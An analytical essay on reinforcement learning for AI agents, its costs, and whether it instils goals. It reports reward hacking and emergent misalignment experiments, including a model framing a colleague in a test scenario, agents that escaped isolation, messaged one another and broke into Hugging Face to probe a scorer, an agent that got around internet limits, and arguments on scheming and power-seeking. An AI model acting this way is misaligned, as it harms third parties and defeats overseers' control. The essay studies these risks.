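The figures also leave out the search for training settings that work. Vattikonda and colleagues ran 1,370 training configurations, and the best settings changed with the amount of SFT. For instance, giving the model more of the tasks it had partly mastered helped when RL started from the original chat model but hurt when RL followed SFT. Even with good settings, every agent failed the same 14 of WorkArena's 33 tasks.

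Some agents also damaged their environments. One agent, asked to order hardware, edited its homepage to add a direct link to the order form. The change remained for later agents, which then failed for reasons unrelated to their own choices. Developers have to pay for isolation and resets as well as the environment itself.

The researchers got similar results when they repeated the experiment with Qwen models, but the "RL" in those runs was rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The Qwen results are therefore evidence for practice with feedback more than for GRPO in particular.

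They recommend switching to RL early, though not immediately. For mathematics, *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) instead recommends continuing SFT until it stops helping. In its experiments, switching late reduced the gain from RL but produced a higher final score. Both could be good advice, since the most efficient way to reach a given score may not be the way to reach the highest one.

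*SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that good supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also shorten the RL that follows. After SFT on mathematics, a 50-step RL run at a higher learning rate came within 0.7 points of a 500-step run when tested on unfamiliar benchmarks. SFT took little compute compared with RL because the model didn't have to generate several attempts at every problem.

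### Practising one turn at a time

A developer can also reduce the cost of RL by training the model only on the decisions that matter. *PivotRL* (2026), from researchers at NVIDIA and the University of California, Berkeley, starts with demonstrations that a developer might otherwise use for SFT. It gives the model the history up to one turn of a demonstration and has it propose several next actions. A verifier scores each action, so the model can learn from a single turn instead of a whole attempt.

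At 71% of randomly chosen turns, the agent's proposed actions either all succeeded or all failed, so it learned nothing from them. PivotRL tests the turns in advance and keeps only the difficult ones with mixed results. It also accepts any action that does the same job as the demonstrator's. When the reward instead required an exact match, the agent did slightly worse than with supervised fine-tuning.

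The researchers started both methods from the same Qwen reasoning model and gave them the same demonstrations:

| Trained and tested on | Before training | SFT | PivotRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that require tools | 44.4% | 58.4% | 63.8% |
| Software repair | 19.1% | 37.4% | 32.7% |
| Terminal commands | 5.4% | 13.8% | 20.0% |
| Web research | 2.5% | 1.5% | 11.3% |

SFT did better than PivotRL on software repair, the task where imitation has produced its best agents. But across eight tests of other abilities, such as mathematics and translation, SFT lowered the average score by 9.8 points, while PivotRL raised it by 0.2. The worst drop came after SFT on terminal commands, when the model's accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell from 86.0% to 21.6%.

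One explanation is that the two methods change the model's probabilities differently. SFT raises the probability of the exact text in the demonstration. PivotRL raises the total probability of all the acceptable actions and, in the ideal case, preserves the relative probabilities within the acceptable group and within the unacceptable group. This makes training less likely to change the model's behavior on unrelated tasks. Raoof and colleagues' results suggest that more varied demonstrations would also have prevented some of the damage to performance on those tasks.

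On software repair, PivotRL reached the same accuracy as ordinary multi-turn RL with about a quarter as many turns and less than a fifth of the time. The researchers didn't compare its compute use with that of SFT, which needs no practice turns and probably uses even less. PivotRL still needs a teacher to provide demonstrations to start from.

NVIDIA used PivotRL to train its Nemotron-3-Super model. During the reinforcement learning (RL) stage, the model's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 12.9% to 61.3%. That stage also included RL on reasoning and chat, so PivotRL may not account for the whole gain, but a gain this large helps explain why a company would pay for the stage.

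### Training someone else's model

Companies that can't afford to pretrain a large model can still apply RL to one whose parameters another company has released. Cursor, which makes a code editor, built its coding agent Composer 2 this way, starting from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi K2.5 had very probably been trained with RL already. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on code, a short SFT stage, and then large-scale RL on realistic programming tasks.

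Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench and 73.7% on SWE-bench Multilingual, which Cursor describes as comparable to the best systems. These scores reflect the extra pretraining as well as RL. In a smaller experiment, Cursor gave three copies of a Qwen coding model different amounts of extra pretraining and then the same RL. The copies that had become better at predicting code earned higher rewards after RL. This supports Barak's view that much of a model's ability comes from learning to predict.

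RL let Cursor train the model for its own product, in an environment that closely imitated real sessions. Part of the reward taught the model how much effort a request deserved. The penalty for effort *x*, a weighted total of tokens, tool calls and turns, was

$$C(x)=\frac{(1+kx)^{1-q}-1}{k(1-q)}$$

where *k* and *q* control the shape of the curve. Each extra unit of effort adds a penalty of about (1 + *kx*)^(−*q*), which gets smaller as the work continues. If *k* were 1 and *q* were 0.5, the hundredth unit would cost a tenth as much as the first. The model therefore has a strong incentive to answer easy requests quickly but can keep working on hard ones. It learned, for example, to make several tool calls at once. This is close to Gwern's idea of a system that learns how much computation to use.

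The model sometimes learned unwanted habits, such as writing long chains of reasoning in code comments or using only the terminal among its tools. Cursor's researchers watched for such behaviour and occasionally added rewards to correct it.

Cursor also reports that the model's average score and its best score over several attempts both rose during RL. Yue and colleagues had found that RL narrowed the set of mathematics problems a model could solve given many attempts. Cursor's result is some evidence that RL on long coding tasks can widen the set of problems a model can solve, though Cursor was evaluating its own product.

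Cursor's next model, Composer 2.5, used the same Kimi checkpoint. Cursor says that 85% of the model's total computation went into its own additional training and RL, rather than Moonshot's original training. Some of that 85% was more prediction training. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the agent third on its index of coding agents and second on both time and cost per task.

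Cursor has since begun training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much computation. RL on another company's pretrained model was evidently enough to build a competitive product, but Cursor also expects a large gain from better pretraining.

Smaller companies can buy RL as a service. Kourabi and Patel describe start-ups that train a customer's agent for narrow jobs, such as opening and closing support tickets, often using small Qwen models. Some sold at a loss, charging about a fifth of the price of OpenAI's equivalent service. Their customers might therefore be less willing to use RL at a price that covered the start-ups' costs.

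### The pauses of 2026

In August and September 2026, two of the largest developers stopped some of their RL, which suggests that competition does not force them to keep training whatever happens. After its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the RL that prepared its latest models for deployment. Its largest planned RL run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company began releasing the model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

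On 31 August 2026, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks and had also halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities. It doesn't seem to have published when each environment returned to use. The company kept releasing models, including Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, so the pause affected only part of its training.

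OpenAI then announced a much wider pause after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. By 25 September, the company had said it would stop all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By 7 October, the company had apparently not announced a restart.

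These decisions show that a leading company can give up weeks of training and a planned release, even with tens of billions of dollars in annual revenue at stake. Commercial pressure is strong, but managers can resist it for a while when the danger is immediate and public. The decisions are weaker evidence that managers would resist it when a danger is only forecast, because something had already gone wrong before each of OpenAI's pauses.

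Neither company announced a plan to replace RL. OpenAI restarted its August run within weeks, and the condition it set in September was better safeguards, not a different training method. This is weak evidence that OpenAI's managers thought they had no competitive substitute, because two weeks is too short to redesign a training programme. The September pause also covered any training with tools, so switching from RL to SFT wouldn't have let the company continue.

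A long pause would be a better test, because each month that a company pauses alone, it loses more customers to its rivals and gives them more time to catch up. OpenAI's first pause ended before either effect could become very large, and the September one had lasted only about two weeks by 7 October.

### An AI that doesn't act

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a more lasting form of restraint, a Scientist AI that would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would include a measure of uncertainty in their output, so that the system didn't present one theory as certain when several fitted the evidence.

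A Scientist AI resembles the kind of tool that Gwern expected to lose to agents. A company could turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking it which command is most likely to fix a bug and then running that command. The agent might not be very good, since a predictor can be wrong about its own influence or its ability to finish a plan. A Scientist AI would therefore stay non-agentic only if its owners chose not to build such a loop, and customers who want finished work would give them a reason to build it.

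Gwern's argument about capability weakens the proposal less. He would expect a system that can't run its own experiments to learn more slowly. But if Barak is right that most knowledge comes from predicting existing data, a Scientist AI could still learn nearly as much as an agent. It could also suggest experiments for people to run, though this would bring the delays that Gwern describes.

Because some developers may keep building agents, Bengio and colleagues suggest that a Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail. It would estimate the chance that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and block the action if that chance was too high. In this role it wouldn't have to compete with agents. In the earlier example of a coding agent, a programmer's approvals stretched a 5-minute job to 20 minutes. If a guardrail checked each action in 2 seconds instead, the job would take 7 minutes.

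Companies under commercial pressure would be much more willing to adopt a safeguard that adds two minutes than one that requires them to give up agents. But the guardrail would still have to be accurate, and nobody has yet shown that it could reliably judge the actions of an agent more capable than itself.

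## Whether reinforcement learning gives a model goals

Bengio and colleagues fear agents that pursue goals of their own, so they propose an AI that doesn't act. RL can make agents better at long tasks, but skill at a task doesn't imply a goal beyond it. An agent that learns to repair date filters might have learned only how to repair software. Or it might also have learned to work harder at any job it gets, or to pursue something nobody asked for, such as a high score. So far, researchers have better measurements of how hard models work at assigned goals than of whether they pursue unassigned ones.

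### Measuring effort separately from skill

Everitt and colleagues compare what a model achieves with what its own abilities would allow:

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{model}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

*R* is the score on a task. A model that uses its abilities fully gets a GD of 1, even if it does the task badly, and a model that does no better than random choice gets 0.

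In one task, the model gets three to five blocks, each 5 to 10 cm tall, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. Each measurement is typically off by about a tenth of the block's height, but the model can measure as often as it likes. Two blocks picked at random make a 15 cm tower on average. Suppose a model's measuring skill would let it average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 15.9 cm. Its GD is then (15.9 − 15)/(16.8 − 15), or 0.5.

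To estimate the score each model would get if it fully used its abilities, the researchers asked it only to measure a block and recorded its errors. They then simulated thousands of towers chosen with measurement errors of that size.

They tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and most models fell clearly short on some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Schmied and colleagues saw the same gap between knowing and doing in bandit tasks.

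The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, and in a similar order in a test where a tower of 15 blocks fell down and the model could rebuild it or give up. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed well below its ability. Goal-directedness in this sense therefore seems to be a fairly stable trait of a model.

These results don't show whether RL produces the trait. The models differed in much more than their RL training. The researchers also had to leave out reasoning models, which usually get far more RL training, because those models kept making up the environment's replies. In addition, the test covers only the goal in the prompt, and a model that measures once may instead be following a preference for short answers that it learned in training.

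It isn't always possible to tell a goal from a habit by behaviour alone. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* therefore combines behavioural tests with probes, small programs meant to read information about the goal from a model's internal activity. In the behavioural tests, the agent coped with changes that left the task equally difficult, but irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour.

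### The case that reinforcement learning creates goals

One argument starts from the delay between an action and its feedback. In pretraining, the model gets feedback on each token immediately and mostly doesn't learn to take the consequences of its choices into account. In RL, an action can get credit for all the rewards that follow, so an action that earns no reward itself can become more likely because it helps the agent earn reward later. Suppose an agent gets administrator access before it starts work on a date filter, and the access helps it finish. If access helps with many other tasks too, training may teach the agent to get access first whatever the task is.

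The argument that reinforcement learning gives a model goals is stronger when the training tasks vary. An agent rewarded for collecting coins that always lie in the same places can memorise a route. If the coins move, it needs a way to find them wherever they are, which starts to look like having coins as a goal.

AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental goals" for steps that help an agent reach other ends, such as gaining access or avoiding shutdown. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental goals, including gaining power.

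In *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an essay from around the end of 2024, Brandes argues on similar grounds that developers should stick to language modelling. He thinks a model that imitates human text has little reason to exceed human ability or to plan a deception. He is more worried about "open-ended RL", which rewards a model for solving hard problems. This training encourages planning, doesn't limit the model to human ability, and rewards written reasoning only for leading to the right result. The model might then write reasoning that looks sensible but hides what drives its answer.

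Brandes doesn't object to RLHF, which he thinks makes models more helpful without making them much more capable. A commenter asked why strategic lying should be a danger in open-ended RL but not in RLHF, since both train on reward. Brandes replied that planning ahead helps solve a complex problem but does little to make a short piece of text more pleasing. This distinction is reasonable, but it depends on how long and difficult the task is, so it implies that RLHF on week-long projects would be dangerous and that RL on simple sums would not.

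Other commenters pointed out that people will build agents from language models anyway, by running them in a loop. One commenter preferred a weaker model that writes out long reasoning to a stronger one that reasons internally, because people can at least read the written reasoning. Brandes answered that developers shouldn't accept a dangerous level of ability and then look for the safest way to reach it.

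Other AI safety writers have since said they expect RL to push a model most strongly towards choosing actions by their outcomes when RL makes up a large share of training and the tasks are long and require general problem-solving. An action in a short task has few later effects for the model to learn from, and a model trained on narrow tasks may learn to plan only in similar situations.

These writers think the order of training offers some protection. Prediction shapes the model first, and a decent character probably doesn't make a model worse at mathematics, so RL would do little to remove it. But they expect competition to end this protection, because a company whose agents can handle long projects can use them to speed up its own AI research.

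The direction of this argument is plausible, and Ord's estimates suggest that RL's share of training has grown a great deal. But without a threshold for how much RL is too much, the argument is hard to test against any particular model.

### Reward as a training signal

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that trained models do not generally pursue reward. A model normally doesn't see its reward. Training strengthens whatever computation led to the rewarded action, and that computation need not include any idea of reward.

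Suppose RL has made an agent very good at passing software tests. It may have learned to rerun the tests after every edit, read error messages closely and double-check its first guess. It may instead have learned to aim for working software, for tests that pass, or even for a high score. If these all led to the same actions in training, they earned the same reward, so researchers can't tell from the reward which of them the agent learned.

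*Fitness-Seekers*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, treats this ambiguity as a greater concern. A model might seek reward, or something close to it, such as being the version that the company deploys. It might have a long-term goal and earn reward only to keep training from changing that goal, which Redwood calls scheming. Or it might have a mix of narrower motives that together earn just as much reward.

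Redwood thinks there is a serious possibility that training gives a model a simple aim, such as getting reward, because one aim can work across every training task. It considers scheming somewhat less natural, since a schemer has to keep reasoning about whether to cooperate, and training might remove reasoning that never changes the result. Both arguments depend on what is simple for a neural network, which nobody can yet measure well.

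Turner's argument therefore shows that we can't infer that a model wants reward just because it was trained with reward. The model could still have dangerous goals, because it could have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied reward in training, and that goal could be worse than pursuing reward itself.

Redwood suggests that developers could test whether a model seeks reward above all by giving it real control over its own training in a sealed environment and telling it so. A reward-seeking model should set its reward to the maximum. But it might reasonably suspect a trick, and training it to behave well in such tests could simply teach it not to believe the offer.

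### Characters learned from text

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, look for a model's motives in its pretraining. In their account, a model that learns to predict text learns to simulate many characters, real and fictional. Later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant, and users are in effect talking to that character. This would explain the paper's observation that some assistants seem frustrated when they struggle with a task, though nobody trained them to.

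If this is right, the effect of RL depends on what kind of character would behave in the rewarded way. Rewarding an agent for patient debugging might favour a conscientious programmer, while rewarding it for deleting failing tests might favour a dishonest one, who would probably lie about other things too.

RL can still be dangerous on the persona account, but under different conditions. The worry about outcomes applies to long tasks and strong optimisation, even when every reward is deserved. The persona account suggests that a little RL could do a lot of damage if it rewards the wrong thing. That account may also fit lightly trained models better than heavily trained ones, because enough RL could produce behaviour that no character in the training text would show.

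### Short tasks and strong claims

Rohin Shah, a Google DeepMind researcher and one of Everitt's co-authors, draws a different conclusion from the length of tasks. In a June 2026 interview, he said that developers were running RL on attempts lasting a week at most, not years. He therefore expects models to learn to grab short-term reward rather than develop the ambitious, long-range goals that would lead them to seek power.

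Redwood Research makes a related point about models that seek reward. An agent whose task ends as soon as it has built one piece of software has no time to take over anything before the reward arrives, but an agent that treats months of work as a single task might have enough time.

Shah was describing training as it was then, and the limit can change. In July 2026, OpenAI wrote that its long-running models might act on their own for days or even weeks. That statement was about models in use, so it doesn't contradict him, but companies have an obvious reason to train models on the kind of work they sell. A habit learned on short tasks could also extend to longer ones. An agent that has learned to remove obstacles to finishing a job may do the same on a job that lasts a year.

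Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions the step from having goals to seeking power. He separates three claims that people often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

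Thorstad accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. To show that AI agents would disempower humanity, one must show that they would care almost nothing about what they destroyed.

Flawed training isn't enough to show that an agent would be dangerous. An agent that slightly overvalued green tea would be misaligned, but nobody would need to fear it. Thorstad grants that rewards can be badly specified and that goals can generalise badly. In one well-known case, an agent trained to open chests with keys learned to collect keys for their own sake. But he thinks such examples depend on the systems being very simple. When he asked GPT-4o to imagine that its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider giving people tumours to speed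 up the research.

His distinction is useful, and the strong claim does need more support than it usually gets. His evidence about language models is weaker. GPT-4o's response to a hypothetical question shows that it can give the answer a decent agent would give, but not that an agent would act accordingly after extensive RL. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not reliably follow even its own advice about measuring blocks.

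An agent can also be dangerous without threatening humanity. One that breaks into another company's computers to finish a job satisfies Goal Pursuit and harms that company.

### Instrumental reasoning during training

If RL steadily created instrumental goals, one might expect more signs of them as training continued. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) looked for this increase in OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with copies available from many points in its training. Its developers trained it with SFT, then DPO, which learns from preferences, and then RL with verifiable rewards.

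The researchers gave 16 of these copies the same 76 prompts from InstrumentalEval, a benchmark He et al. created in 2025 to compare RL-based models with others. In one prompt, the model is organising a climate conference, learns that influential sceptics plan to attend, and has to describe any steps that people might not notice. In another, it manages a project for a boss who may replace it, and has to report that a team member is ill. GPT-4o judged how far each response showed instrumental reasoning such as deception or avoiding shutdown.

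| Point in training | Responses judged instrumental |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 25.0% |
| After DPO | 38.2% |
| RL, step 200 | 46.1% |
| RL, step 600 | 31.6% |
| RL, step 800 | 22.4% |
| RL, step 1,375 | 17.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe instrumental responses becoming more common early in RL and then less common. The evidence for the fall is fairly convincing. Between SFT and the final model, 13 prompts stopped producing instrumental responses and 3 started to. If the later training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a 32-billion-parameter version, from 35.5% after SFT to 22.4% at the end.

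The early rise is doubtful. Most of it came from DPO, before RL began. The other eight copies saved during the first 450 steps of RL scored between 34% and 41%, close to the DPO model, so the peak at step 200 may be noise. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at that peak, compared with 88% for the final model.

This result conflicts with Brandes's view, at least in this one model. Training on preferences, which he considers fairly safe, came with an increase, while RL on problems with checkable answers came with a decrease. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that a model gains little from gathering resources or deceiving anyone when a verifier checks its mathematics or code.

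Other explanations are less comforting. RL may have made the model less likely to write such reasoning without changing its underlying tendencies, as the researchers acknowledge. They also cut off every response at 1,024 tokens. RL often makes a model's reasoning longer, as it did for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, so the later copies might have run out of space before reaching a plan.

The prompts also test only how a model describes what it would do, without giving it anything to act on. And RL on checkable answers is very different from training on the week-long, open-ended tasks that most worry people. The result is evidence against the claim that any RL makes a model more power-seeking, but it provides little evidence about agents trained on long projects.

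### When training rewards cheating

A model that is rewarded for cheating may also learn worse behavior. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in its coding environments also misbehaved elsewhere, for example by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims. AI safety researchers call this spread from one narrow fault to many others emergent misalignment.

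Outsiders couldn't inspect Anthropic's models or training tasks, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the result with open ones in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained OLMo and GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three known loopholes, such as ending the program before any test could fail. In some runs the prompt described the loopholes, and in others the model had first learned about them from about 70,000 made-up articles and blog posts.

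Most models learned to cheat, but misalignment beyond cheating varied between tests and between training runs. In one test, the model works as a trading assistant and learns that its firm will expand the AI trading program if one more human manager is caught breaking the rules. After training on the made-up documents, one 7-billion-parameter OLMo model framed a colleague in 65% of attempts. A second run of the same training gave 39%, and two runs of a larger model gave 25% and 15%. The average misalignment rates for these four runs across all the tests were between 6% and 13%.

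Another team trained GPT-OSS-120b and a much larger open model, Kimi K2.5, on more varied tasks with more kinds of loophole. Both models learned to cheat, and GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" first, but they showed almost no misalignment on Anthropic's tests. Earlier researchers had produced broad misalignment without RL, by fine-tuning models on insecure code. Learning to cheat through RL is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of misalignment.

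In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) provide the clearest test of whether misalignment comes from RL itself or from what it rewards. They trained Llama-3.3-70B with GRPO on 103 programming problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by exploiting the tests. Within 24 steps it learned to cheat nearly every time, and its misalignment on separate tests rose along with the cheating. They then trained it on a version with the loopholes closed, and misalignment didn't rise. Both cases used RL, so the increase came from what RL rewarded.

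In a third version, the model could still cheat, but it was told during training that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this case. It cheated just as thoroughly, yet scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never learned to cheat. Rewarding the same cheating therefore led to different behaviour elsewhere, depending on what the cheating meant in context. This fits the persona selection model well and supports Turner's view that the reward alone doesn't determine what a model learns to pursue. However, Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit from such instructions in their models, so the effect may not be general.

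Jose and Stastny also tried to change the model's view of cheating before RL. They trained it on about 56,000 made-up documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. Afterwards, the model gave favorable answers about reward hacking and defended it in debate. But after RL trained it to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. A model's statements about its values can evidently be a poor guide to how later training will change it, which is another reason to be careful with GPT-4o's good answer about cancer.

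OpenAI saw a similar contrast between two versions of its reasoning model o3-mini during RL (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). Deception about tool use increased in the version that had learned to hack its programming tests and decreased in the baseline version.

Across these experiments, the quality of the reward seems to matter more than whether RL is used. But most of them involve short programming problems, so they leave open whether training on long tasks with perfectly sound rewards would still teach a model to seek power. They also don't include a model trained to imitate demonstrations of cheating on the same tasks, which would show whether learning to cheat through practice does more harm than learning it from demonstrations.

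### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation of their hacking skills. METR reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

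This looks like what one would expect from agents that RL had taught to seek reward. But a thorough agent might do the same without valuing reward, because knowing how someone will judge the work helps with almost any job. The agents also had instructions to hack, and a model playing a determined hacker might have gone too far in the same way.

METR inferred the agents' motive partly from what they wrote, which can be misleading. In some of Golechha and colleagues' runs, models cheated while writing as though they were solving the problem honestly. This happened more often when training included a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model.

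Even if we knew the agents' motive, we wouldn't know where it came from. The agents had learned from pretraining, from examples and from RL. They also had particular instructions, a flawed barrier around them and hundreds of other agents to talk to. Removing any one of these might have prevented the attack. To isolate the effect of RL, OpenAI would have to run the same evaluation, in a properly sealed environment, on agents with the same pretraining and similar skill that had learned by imitation. Agents that skilled would be hard to train without either RL or an RL-trained teacher.
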